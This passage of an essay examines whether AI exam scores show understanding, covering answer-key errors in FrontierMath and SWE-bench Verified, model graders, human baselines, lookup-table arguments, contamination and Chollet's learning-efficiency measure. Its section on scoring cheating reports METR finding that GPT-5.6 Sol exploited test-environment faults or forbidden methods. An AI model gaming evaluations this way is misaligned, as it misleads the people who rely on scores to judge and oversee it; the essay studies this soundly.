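A faulty key can also rank candidates in the wrong order. With the same 5% of errors in the key, a candidate who gets 96% of the sound items right and repeats none of the key's mistakes scores 91.2%. A candidate who gets 94% of the sound items right and repeats half of the mistakes scores 91.8%. Human specialists may be more like the second candidate, because they often learned from the same textbooks as the person who wrote the key. A machine that knew more than they did could then miss a threshold based on their scores.

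In 2026 the organisations behind two prominent benchmarks checked their own work and found many errors. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems, nearly all unpublished, that the research institute Epoch AI maintains. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, so few people can check the answers. In May 2026 Epoch announced on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A human review followed, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the final figure as 42%. Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12.

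If each of those errors had made the keyed answer wrong, an infallible mathematician would have scored 58% on the old version. The true figure was probably higher, since a problem can contain a wording error and still have a correct keyed answer. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a news aggregator's summary, models' scores rose after the correction while their ranking stayed broadly the same. The formula predicts this pattern when no model repeats the key's mistakes, because the errors then reduce every score by the same proportion.

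SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. A model reads a description of a problem, changes the code, and passes if the new code satisfies automatic tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI built the set in 2024 from a larger collection, with three experts reviewing each task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later review of 138 of the tasks, each by at least six software engineers. At least 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one task fails any solution without a function named `get_annotation`, which its description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features not mentioned in the description, and the remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

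OpenAI picked the 138 tasks because its o3 model had failed to solve them consistently in 64 runs, so the rate of 59.4% does not apply to the whole set. The audit found 82 flawed tasks, about 16% of the 500, and the total could be higher because it left out the other 362. This selection was also a poor way to find the opposite fault, where the tests accept bad code, because o3 would have appeared to solve those tasks.

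If nobody could pass the 82 flawed tasks without inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9% by the time of the audit. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. A score close to 100% on a flawed examination can therefore be a sign that the candidate has seen the answers.

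### Answers without a fixed form

FrontierMath avoids one marking problem by asking for answers, often whole numbers, that a computer can compare with the key. This restricts what the examination covers. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post, argues that competitions with whole-number answers usually require rather different skills from other mathematics problems, such as proofs.

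When candidates can write their answers in any form, someone has to decide whether each answer is equivalent to the one in the key. AI researchers often give this job to another language model. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) had two such graders mark five models' answers to more than 4,000 olympiad-level problems. Replacing the older grader, Omni-Judge, with GPT-5 mini moved Gemini 3 Pro into first place. On the hardest problems, one model's score differed by 12 percentage points between the graders.

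Two mathematicians then examined 100 of the 338 cases in which the graders disagreed about an answer from GPT-5. Excluding cases where the problem or the answer key was faulty, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, mostly because it failed to recognise that two expressions were equal. In one case the only difference was an unsimplified fraction.

GPT-5 mini, the better grader, made a different kind of mistake. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers $(m, n)$ for which $mn - 1$ divides $m^2 + n^2$. The key lists only (2, 1), (3, 1) and their reversals, but (9, 2) also works, since 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave a general condition that covers every such pair. Omni-Judge marked this answer right, but GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because it was instructed to treat the key as correct. The key's answer was wrong or incomplete in 11 of the 100 cases.

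Essays, proofs and designs usually have no single right answer to put in an answer key. Markers can use a rubric, which lists the qualities that earn marks, or give one overall grade. An engineer can calculate whether a proposed bridge would carry its load, but must judge whether it suits the site. As a safeguard, two people usually mark the work separately and a third settles any disagreement.

In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) marked AI systems' proofs much as mathematics journals review papers. They gave four systems ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published. Thirty specialists refereed the 39 solutions, with two or three assigned to each. Code names hid which system had written each solution. Each solution received one of four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or rejection. The top two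 grades counted as a pass, and at least one system passed on seven of the ten problems.

The score of the best single system is less certain. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives it as "six or seven" out of ten, because it was unclear whether some proofs needed only minor revisions. If the pass mark had been 70%, the result would have depended on how the referees treated those borderline proofs. The referees often found that AI solutions set out the routine steps in meticulous detail but treated the hardest ones superficially, so a marker who gave credit for each well-written step could easily be too generous.

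*IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level proofs, also measured how far markers agree, by having several people grade the same solutions from 0 to 3. Pairs of graders gave the same grade in 56.2% of comparisons and were within one point of each other in 89.6%. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the proof contained faulty logic, a yes-or-no question on which random answers would match half the time.

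Experts disagree about how to mark simpler material too. In *Seeing the Big Picture* (2025), two expert mathematics teachers rated 150 pieces of students' handwritten work and at first agreed on about 76% of them. A third teacher helped to settle nearly all the disagreements, but on 10 to 20 pieces experts could reasonably have differed about whether the student was right. If such an item has no correct mark, no rule can mark it perfectly, so a perfect examination would have to leave it out even if it tests something important.

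The evidence on model graders is mixed. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) reports that graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants agreed on the quality of 86.67% of the solutions they marked, while agreement between a model and either group was between 62% and 68%. The model often spotted a real mistake but took off more marks for it than the assistants did, and it required steps that the course allowed students to skip. In *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), the best model graders matched human grades at least as closely as two human graders matched each other. *GTBench* (2026), which covers proofs in graph theory, measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Its human experts reached 0.52 to 0.57 with each other and 0.48 to 0.64 with a model. Matching human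 markers is not a demanding standard when they agree only this well with each other.

For proofs, examiners can avoid much of this by requiring candidates to write in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. No similar method exists for essays. Epoch AI points out that the Lean check is only reliable if someone has translated the problem correctly. A mistake in the translation has much the same effect as a mistake in an answer key.

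### How to score cheating

An examination also needs rules of conduct, and how examiners score a breach can decide the result. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. It detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. By cheating, METR means exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden methods instead of solving the task as intended.

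| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these measurements robust. If an examiner had set the pass mark at a 40-hour working week, the model would have failed under the standard rule and passed under the other two.

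All three rules have drawbacks. Scoring cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, when it might have been able to. Leaving the attempts out left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a capable model, so the interval became very wide. Scoring cheating as success rewards the model for finding a loophole, which could make sense in a test of hacking but not in the learner task, where a pass is supposed to show that the learner knows the domain.

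Universities generally fail students who cheat, partly to deter others, without claiming that they knew nothing. The same rule is the safest one for machines if examiners interpret the result the same way. A high score is evidence of ability if the examiners catch the cheating, but a low score may only show that the model cheated often. According to METR, the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so even the standard score depends partly on that wording.

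### The people behind the pass mark

A threshold of 100% would exclude every human, but the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2 shows how 100% can look like a human score. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, tested candidate puzzles on 407 people, who solved 62% of the test grids they attempted, including those in puzzles that did not make the final set. Other ways of counting give 66% and 75%. Epoch AI gives the average human score as 60%. Participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each puzzle they solved, which gave them a reason to skip the hard ones, so these figures may understate what people can do.

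ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the organisers' summary, has a section headed "Humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2". This means that each puzzle was solved by at least two people, not that any one person solved them all. About nine or ten people tried each candidate puzzle, and the organisers kept only those that at least two people solved. A puzzle that most people can't solve can meet this requirement. If only one person in five can solve it, there is a 62% chance that at least two people in a random group of ten will.

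A group can greatly outperform its average member because different people solve different puzzles. *H-ARC* (2024) found that for 98.8% of the puzzles in an earlier version, at least one of about ten randomly assigned people on the internet found the answer. A machine that scored 70% on ARC-AGI-2 would beat the average participant but fall 30 points short of the participants as a group. For the game-based successor, ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announces that the baseline is changing from the second-best human player on each level to the median player. This can raise a system's score even if the system stays the same.

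The average adult is a reasonable reference group for puzzles that need no training. But the average adult knows almost no organic chemistry, so a machine could match them on a multiple-choice paper by guessing. The learner task suggests a better comparison, which is to give people the same study material as the machine and then test them. The reference group would then be trained students, as at Feigenbaum's lower checkpoints. His top stage uses an eminent specialist. *A Definition of AGI* uses a well-educated adult, who falls somewhere between the average adult and the specialist.

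The most demanding reference group is a composite of specialists, in which the best available person answers each question. No individual has to reach this standard, and even a small group can score much higher together than any of its members would alone. For example, *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (Anthony, 2016), a forecasting question on the website Metaculus, describes a two-hour examination for a machine and three graduate students from leading research universities, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science. All four may use the internet, and the machine must outscore at least two of the students. In late 2025, the site's forecasters, about 2,800 of them, put the chance that a machine would do this before 2040 at 96%.

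Suppose that each of three subjects supplies a third of the questions, and that each of three students gets 90% in their own subject and 50% in the other two. Each student then scores about 63% overall. A machine that gets 70% in every subject would outscore all three, although each student would beat it by 20 points in their own subject. A composite of the three students would score 90%, well above the machine. Beating the individual students would show that the machine is a better all-rounder than most such students, which is impressive, but not that it is as good as a physicist at physics.

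The result of a single contest is also partly luck. A machine exactly as good as a typical student in this group would have an even chance of finishing first or second among the four candidates, which counts as a win. Telling it apart from a clearly better machine would take several contests with different students. However, the interviewers choose questions that favour the students, so a win means more than it would on an ordinary examination.

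Some people object that a standard most humans fail should not be called "human-level". The objection applies most obviously to composite standards, but also to some that sound modest. One such standard might require a machine to do better than the median adult in each of ten domains. If abilities in those domains were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. Abilities tend to go together, so the true share would be higher, but most people would still fail. Muehlhauser observes in the post for MIRI that individual people are terrible or mediocre at most tasks and far better than average at only a few.

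He defends the vocational exams on the ground that a machine can study far more than any person, which is a good argument for setting a hard examination. If a machine has studied for the equivalent of many lifetimes and still cannot pass examinations that an ordinary student passes after a single course, it is probably a worse learner than the student. But passing would not show that it is as good a learner, because it may have made up for slow learning with more study.

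That defence does not justify the name "human-level" either, because a machine that matched a composite of specialists would be far beyond any individual human. The composite is a suitable standard for judging whether one system could replace all of a hospital's consultants. Comparing the machine with students who have taken the same course is a better way to find out whether it can learn a domain as well as a person can.

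## Whether full marks show understanding

Suppose the examiners have agreed on what the exam covers, the answer key has no mistakes, and a machine gets full marks after studying the same contract law textbook as a class of students. If one of the students got full marks, her lecturers would say she understands contract law, meaning roughly that she could apply it to cases the course never mentioned. Whether they can say the same of the machine depends on how else it could have earned the marks.

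### Block's machine

The simplest alternative to understanding is that somebody wrote the answers down in advance. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block used this possibility to argue that no test of behaviour can define intelligence. He considered typed conversations with a judge that last an hour at most. The number of possible conversations is finite because people can only type so much in an hour. In principle, a large team of programmers could list every conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. To give the replies a consistent personality, they might write what a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say.

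The machine that uses this list is very simple. When the judge types a sentence, it finds the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge replies, it looks for conversations that begin with the three sentences so far and types the fourth. Its replies are sensible whatever the judge says, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of everything it says, including any good puns.

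Block rejects the objection that any machine's intelligence would then belong to its programmers. If programmers gave a machine general methods of learning and solving problems, they would not have thought of its answers themselves, and the intelligence would be the machine's own. He also doesn't require machines to think as people do. If we traded and exchanged films with Martians, then discovered that their minds worked quite differently from ours, he would still call them intelligent. But he doesn't count merely repeating someone else's thinking as intelligence. He compares it to a man who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves onto the other's board. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes.

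Block's argument applies to a perfect examination. If the answer key lists every question in the domain with its correct answer, a program that looks up answers in the key will get full marks without understanding the domain. Understanding the domain therefore cannot simply mean getting full marks on a perfect examination. This refutes the definition claim and the strict version of the evidence claim, which says that passing without intelligence is logically impossible. It does not refute the claims that a pass is good everyday evidence of intelligence and that scores measure progress, since neither treats the examination as infallible.

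### The size of the table

Block knew that his machine would have to be enormous. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that there are about $10^{30}$ grammatical sentences of twenty words. Block guessed that $10^{15}$ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, which gave him $10^{1500}$ possible conversations. He argued that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. But whether anyone could build it does matter when we look for everyday evidence of intelligence.

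Hector Levesque (2009), in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, studied this question using arithmetic. He imagined a person in a room who cannot add and who receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. The person has a book with ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number. Each chapter has ten billion sections, one for each possible second number, and so on to a depth of twenty. At the end of the trail is the correct sum, which the person copies out. The book needs

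$$(10^{10})^{20} = 10^{200}$$

entries. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about $10^{100}$, which is generous, since the usual estimate is nearer $10^{80}$. Even on his figure, every atom would have to store $10^{100}$ sums.

A partial table would not help much. Levesque thought $10^{20}$ entries was about the most anyone could store in 2009. A table of that size would have a 1 in $10^{180}$ chance of including a randomly chosen list of twenty numbers.

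A pamphlet would be enough, however, if it listed the sums of all pairs of single digits and explained how to work through the columns from right to left and carry. Levesque says that someone who memorises the pamphlet really can add, even if they have never heard the word "addition". He also considers a person who works through the list by repeatedly using a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. In his view this is still addition, with ten-digit blocks in place of single digits. A candidate who reliably gets these sums right must be breaking the problem into parts and combining the results, because there is no room to store all the answers.

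Levesque then argues that if no trick works for adding twenty numbers, it is ludicrous to expect one to work for an unrestricted conversation in Chinese. This is a good argument against a lookup table, but it does not show that every system that computes its answers understands them. A pocket calculator can add, but few people would say it understands arithmetic. A program might also have thousands of partial rules that usually give the right answer in law or medicine, without having what a lawyer or doctor would call understanding.

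The argument from size does not apply to a perfect examination that sets every item in a domain, because a domain that small also fits in a table of answers. Examiners can set every sum of two positive whole numbers below a thousand, but a phone can store all 998,001 answers. Full marks therefore cannot distinguish a candidate that adds from one that looks up the answers. To tell them apart, the examiners would have to go outside the domain, perhaps by including a four-digit number. When a domain is too large for a table, examiners cannot set every item, but success on a random sample is much better evidence of a general method.

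### Random questions as proof

Shieber makes this reasoning more precise with an idea from computer science called an interactive proof, in which a verifier tests a claim by asking random questions until the chance of being fooled is negligible. Suppose a man claims that two enormous networks of dots and lines have different structures, and the verifier can't check this herself. She secretly picks one network, redraws it with the dots rearranged and asks him which one it came from. He can work it out if the structures are different, but otherwise he can only guess, and his chance of guessing right $k$ times in a row is 1 in $2^k$, or about one in a million after 20 rounds.

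Shieber applies the same logic to a Turing test. Suppose a judge draws $k$ questions at random from all possible questions and requires sensible replies to three-quarters of them. For a machine that could handle no more than half of all possible questions, the probability of passing is at most about

$$e^{-k/16}$$

This probability is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and 1 in $10^{27}$ for 1,000. A machine that passes can therefore almost certainly answer a large share of the unasked questions.

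To pass a conversational test from memory, a machine would need an impossibly large table of replies. Shieber calculates that the universe could store at most $10^{200}$ bits, a deliberately generous estimate. English carries about one bit of information per character, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible conversations. A table covering them all would therefore exceed the limit at about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. Even if the universe could store $10^{1200}$ bits, a conversation of about 800 words would be too long for such a table.

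Shieber agrees with Block that passing cannot logically guarantee intelligence. He claims only to have answered the lookup-machine argument and leaves open that a different argument against the test might succeed. Block also describes a computer that predicts what you would type by calculating the movements of all the particles in your body, and he thinks it would not be intelligent. Shieber's calculation does not rule out this computer, because it might not need a table that grows exponentially with the conversation. Still, Shieber's argument makes a pass strong evidence that the candidate has some general method, as long as the questions are unpredictable and come from a very large range.

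### Predictable questions and leaked answers

Ordinary examinations rarely meet these conditions. Shieber's judge can say any 140 words, but a contract law candidate can predict most of the topics and often the form of the questions. If a licensing body publishes a bank of 5,000 questions, a table of 5,000 answers is enough for full marks.

Shieber also describes the "cooked demo", in which a questioner stays on subjects that she knows the program handles well. A transcript of this demo looks just like an honest pass, because only the questioner knows how she chose the questions. When a company announces a benchmark score, outsiders likewise have to trust that it didn't train the model on the questions.

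Developers train language models on enormous collections of text, much of it from the web. This text may include a benchmark's questions and answers, even if nobody intends to cheat. Researchers call this contamination. In a milder form, the training text contains related information that gives an answer away, as with the release notes that helped GPT-5.2 on SWE-bench Verified.

Students practise on past papers too, but this does no harm if the examiners write new questions each year. Suppose instead that a share $c$ of the items has leaked, that the learner remembers all the leaked answers, and that it would correctly answer a share $U$ of the other items. Its expected score is then

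$$s = c + (1-c)\,U$$

If 40% of the questions have leaked and the learner can answer half of the rest, it scores 70%. The usual margin of error for a random sample does not reveal the problem, because it is valid only if the learner has no special advantage on the sampled questions. On new questions of the same difficulty, its score would fall to 50%. Examiners can use this drop to estimate how much has leaked, but they need to be sure that the new questions aren't harder.

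Unpublished questions avoid most of this problem. Mathematicians had not yet published solutions to First Proof's ten research problems when AI systems, between them, gave passing answers to most of them, so memorisation cannot easily explain the results. Ten problems are too few to show how well the systems understand mathematics in general, but the results are good evidence that the systems can do more than recall proofs.

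In *How to Write Science Questions that are Easy for People*, Ernest Davis (2015) gives an older example of an exam question that a computer could answer without much knowledge of the subject. An American fourth-grade science test asked what the movement of soil by wind or water is called. A web search for almost exactly that phrase found dozens of pages giving it as the definition of erosion.

Davis also noticed that examinations for people leave out what everybody knows. Medical examiners don't ask whether a severed finger will grow back, because they can safely assume that a human candidate knows the answer. A machine with full marks in medicine might still get that question wrong. Davis's views on which questions are hard for computers are now out of date, but examinations written for people still have this gap.

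### Defining a concept and using it

A ten-question examination can work for students because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, give this assumption a mathematical form. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be all the strings of text relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function $f$ that labels each string valid or invalid. There is one correct interpretation, $f^*$, and $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of all interpretations that a person might have. A keystone set $S$ is a minimal set of strings for which

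$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f = f^*$$

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must understand the whole concept. For example, a traditional haiku in English has lines of five, seven and five syllables. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight will make the same mistake in every haiku, so one or two questions will reveal it.

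Let $\mathcal{F}_l$ be the interpretations a language model might have. If one of these agrees with $f^*$ on every keystone question but differs elsewhere, a model with that interpretation can pass without understanding the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages associated with Grigory Potemkin. They say keystone questions are a valid test for models if $\mathcal{F}_l = \mathcal{F}_h$, but it would be enough for every misunderstanding a model might have to be one that people can also have.

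Larger samples do not solve this problem. Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledge that a model that scores 95% on a random sample of questions from a school examination should score about 95% on another sample of the same kind. But it may fail when it has to use the same concepts in a different way.

To measure how often this happens, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias, and then to use each concept in three kinds of task. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The error rates below cover only the concepts that a model had defined correctly.

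| Task | What the model had to do | Reported "potemkin rate" | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Generate | Produce an example that meets given constraints | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Change an example so that it does or does not fit | 0.40 | 40% |

The researchers doubled the classification rate so that a model guessing at random would score 1, and did not change the other two rates. Claude 3.5 did best at generating examples, failing 23% of the time, and Qwen2-VL did worst at 62%. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not follow it, then correctly said that they did not rhyme.

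The forum post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that people can memorise definitions without being able to apply them. If so, a definition is not a keystone for people either. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a keystone may need more than one question, so they also tried requiring correct classifications along with the definition. This only modestly increased how often models went on to answer all ten further questions about the concept correctly. But that standard is demanding, since a candidate with an independent 93% chance of getting each question right would get all ten right only about half the time.

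The same post criticizes the study for not comparing the models with people. The researchers give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they don't report how often people fail the same tasks. The post questions whether people would fail 20–30% of the time. They would probably fail less often on simple rhymes, but this is less clear for identifying psychological biases in the 40 posts from an internet forum. Without human scores, nobody can say how much of the gap is peculiar to machines.

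The formal definition of understanding is also strict. One wrong label anywhere in $\mathcal{X}$ means that $f \neq f^*$, so a person who occasionally made a careless mistake would not understand the concept either. Failing to use a concept 40% of the time is more serious than an occasional slip, but where to draw the line is a matter of judgement.

All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these rates are not estimates for 2026 models. The study also gives little basis for predicting how the rates would change. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out its working before answering, was better than DeepSeek-V3 at recognising whether its own examples fitted a concept, but worse at editing, where 52% of its answers were wrong compared with 36% of V3's.

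### Follow-up questions, oral examinations and altered items

The most direct remedy is to ask candidates to use what they have just explained. After a student defines a concept, an examiner can ask for an example, then for a small change that would make it no longer an example. The potemkin study used follow-up questions of this kind, which revealed failures that asking only for definitions would have missed.

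Examiners can also automate follow-up questions without an answer key. Mancoridis and colleagues gave models questions from a standard benchmark and, when a model answered correctly, asked it to write five related questions. The model then answered these and marked the answers in separate sessions. To catch models that approve everything, they also asked for slightly wrong answers and checked whether the model would reject them. The marking was inconsistent with the intended answers about 31% of the time, a figure they double and report as 0.62. In one case, a model correctly said that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but rejected that answer when marking it. This method exposes contradictions, but a model that makes the same mistake when answering and marking will pass.

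In an oral examination, the examiner can choose each question in response to the last answer. Shieber notes that this can, in theory, expose a weak candidate with far fewer questions than random sampling would need. A table of answers prepared for the likely questions will soon lack the answers needed if the examiner keeps asking "why?" and changing the details.

However, examiners can be too generous in conversation. Block's example is Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If a user mentioned their father, its reply might be a question about what else came to mind when they thought of him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private. In a serious examination, it would help if other people marked the transcript without knowing which candidate was the machine. The examiners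 would also need to prevent outside help. Shieber wrote a six-line program that could pass two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other, much like Block's chess player.

Altered items are easier to standardise. Suppose Anna offers by letter to sell Ben her car. Ben posts his acceptance on Monday, and on Tuesday, before his letter arrives, Anna phones to withdraw the offer. In English law there is usually a contract, because an acceptance by post takes effect when the person posts it. An examiner could change the names and make the car a piano, which should not affect the answer. If candidates do worse on the altered version, they were probably relying on the original wording.

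A change that reverses the answer is more revealing. If Anna's offer had said that she must receive the reply by Friday, posting the letter would not have been enough, and she would have withdrawn in time. A candidate that has only memorised the famous rule about posting will still say that there is a contract. The examiner needs to mix both kinds of change, because a candidate could otherwise learn that any altered question has the opposite answer. Davis similarly warns that if the answer to questions about impossible situations is always "this is impossible", the machine or its designer will soon notice.

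None of these methods proves that a candidate has a concept completely right, and developers can train models on any format that becomes predictable. The methods can still make the everyday evidence much stronger, especially if the examiners write the follow-up questions and alterations after training has finished. The human reference group should answer them too, because some students who can recite the rule about posting will also get Anna's second letter wrong. The examiners need to know how many before they treat that mistake as a sign that the machine does not understand.

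## What the learner knew beforehand and what its learning cost

A machine that answers every follow-up question correctly probably has a general method, but it may have needed a million solved exam papers to learn that method. A student might reach the same standard after one textbook. Most people would say the student was better at learning, even though their marks were equal.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

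François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, built a definition of intelligence on this difference. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that an examination mark measures skill, whereas intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skill. Developers can increase a system's skill without making it better at learning, either by building in knowledge of the task, as Deep Blue's engineers did with chess, or by supplying unlimited practice.

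To show what practice alone can do, Chollet describes a program that stores situations together with good responses to them. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and responds in the same way. Unlike Block's machine, it can handle situations it has not stored, as long as they are similar to ones it has. With enough examples, it could master any video game for which developers can generate unlimited data, but mastering one game would not help it with a different one.

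OpenAI Five learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players, though only in a restricted version of the game with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

A person who plays chess well must have learned it, using abilities that would also have helped them learn other subjects. A machine may play well without those abilities because its programmers had them. Chollet concludes that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is to acquire skills across a broad range of other tasks. The learner task could meet this condition, but only if examiners record what the learner already knew or could do and how much study it needed.

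### A measure of learning efficiency

Chollet makes the idea precise with algorithmic complexity. The complexity of an object $x$, written $H(x)$, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. $H(x \mid y)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $x$ when given $y$ as input. If $y$ contains most of the information needed to produce $x$, $H(x \mid y)$ is small.

Let $S$ be the shortest program that would earn the required mark, $\theta$, on the examination, and let $A_0$ be the learner before it starts to study. The learner's prior knowledge is the share of $S$ that it already has:

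$$P = \frac{H(S) - H(S \mid A_0)}{H(S)}$$

Experience, $E$, is the amount of relevant new information that the learner receives during study, also as a share of $H(S)$. Generalisation difficulty, $G$, is roughly the share of $S$ that neither the learner's starting knowledge nor the simplest program that fits the study material would supply. For one task and one course of study, Chollet's measure then comes down to

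$$I = \theta \cdot \frac{G}{P + E}$$

The full version averages this over many tasks and possible courses of study, and gives more weight to tasks that people value.

Suppose two learners both score 80% in organic chemistry, and both start with a tenth of the necessary knowledge, so $P = 0.1$. One reads a textbook that supplies half of what it needs ($E = 0.5$) and works out the remaining 40% for itself ($G = 0.4$). Its result is $0.8 \times 0.4 / 0.6$, or about 0.53. The other studies a million solved papers, which cover nearly everything on the examination, so $G$ is only 0.05. It also learns slowly and has to see the same information repeatedly, which raises $E$ to 3. Its result is $0.8 \times 0.05 / 3.1$, or about 0.013. By this measure, the first learner is about 40 times as intelligent as the second.

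Chollet counts only information that is still new to the learner, not the number of papers. If a fast learner picks up everything useful from the first ten papers, the other 999,990 add nothing to $E$.

These numbers are invented. Nobody can calculate the real ones because no program can work out the complexity of every object. Chollet offers the formula as a guide and expects researchers to use approximations. He also says that many definitions of intelligence may be valid and that his is not the "one true" definition.

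The formula gives experts low results in their own fields. An experienced chemist already has nearly all of $S$, so her $P$ is close to 1, her $G$ is close to 0, and her result on a chemistry examination is near zero. Learning chemistry did not make her less intelligent, but the examination shows very little about how well she learns. To find that out, examiners would have to teach her something unfamiliar.

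A language model trained on most of the web is in a similar position. It makes little difference whether examiners count that training as prior knowledge or as experience, because the formula adds the two.

### Controls for the learner task

For a fair comparison, Chollet wants to take learners with similar prior knowledge and measure which needs less experience to reach a level of skill that both can attain. Ideally, the test would require only what developmental psychologists call Core Knowledge, the assumptions about objects, purposeful agents, small numbers and basic geometry that people seem to be born with. It would also use no language, which rules out any examination on a textbook. Examiners testing contract law therefore have to accept differences in prior knowledge and keep them as small as they can.

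They can start by testing the learner before it studies. In the notation of the learner task, the gain from study is

$$g = s_{E_2}(A, M, b) - s_{E_1}(A, \varnothing, 0)$$

where $E_1$ and $E_2$ are equally hard papers with different items, and the learner sits $E_1$ with no study material. A learner that goes from 75% to 80% has learned little from the book, whatever its final mark.

However, a low first score does not rule out practice on similar problems. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a test of Google's Gemini 3 on the earlier ARC puzzles, in which numbers stand for colours. The instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code, yet the model's written reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Its training data evidently included plenty of ARC material. The foundation thinks that developers, deliberately or not, trained models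 on so many similar puzzles that the private test puzzles were no longer really new to them. Developers can generate such puzzles by the million, because a computer can check the solutions. Examiners therefore need developers to declare what kinds of problem a system has practised, as well as whether it has seen the actual questions.

Giving a machine and a student the same book does not ensure that they study it equally, since the machine might read it a thousand times and the student once. Chollet lists computation, time, energy and risk as other things examiners might count, and a machine can be low on one of these measures and high on another. Examiners can enforce a strict budget if they run the system themselves. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes a Kaggle competition in which each entry must run offline on one graphics processor for at most nine hours.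 It contrasts these runs with the results that companies' models obtain on public tasks with unlimited resources and no standard verification.

Examiners also have to say which tools the learner may use. Giving a student a calculator slightly changes what an examination tests, and tools can make a much larger difference for a machine.

### Learning a language from a grammar book

Machine Translation from One Book, a benchmark that Garrett Tanzer and colleagues introduced in 2023, comes close to the learner task because it uses a language that could hardly have been in a model's training data. The language, Kalamang, has virtually no presence on the web. A model must translate between Kalamang and English using a small set of supplied materials. According to *Cartridges* (2025), which uses the same benchmark, these are a comprehensive grammar, a bilingual word list and 375 pairs of translated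 sentences.

The set-up meets several of the controls because the material is new, its extent is known, and translation tests whether the learner can use what it has read. But a grammar book contains both explanations and translated example sentences, so a model might translate by imitating the examples without following any of the explanations.

In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock and colleagues (2024) gave models the whole book, only its examples, or the book without its examples. For one sentence they inspected by hand, the model translated better with only the examples than with the whole book, getting "two" and the plural verb right. For another, the whole book led to the worst translation. Only the translation made from the examples alone mostly conveyed "coconut leaves", but it missed "one hundred", which the model got right using the book without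 examples.

A few sentences are not enough to determine how much each part of the book contributes, and students of a language rely on examples too. A more direct test would use sentences that require a rule the book explains but never illustrates. Only a learner that had understood the explanation, rather than just imitated the examples, could succeed on these.

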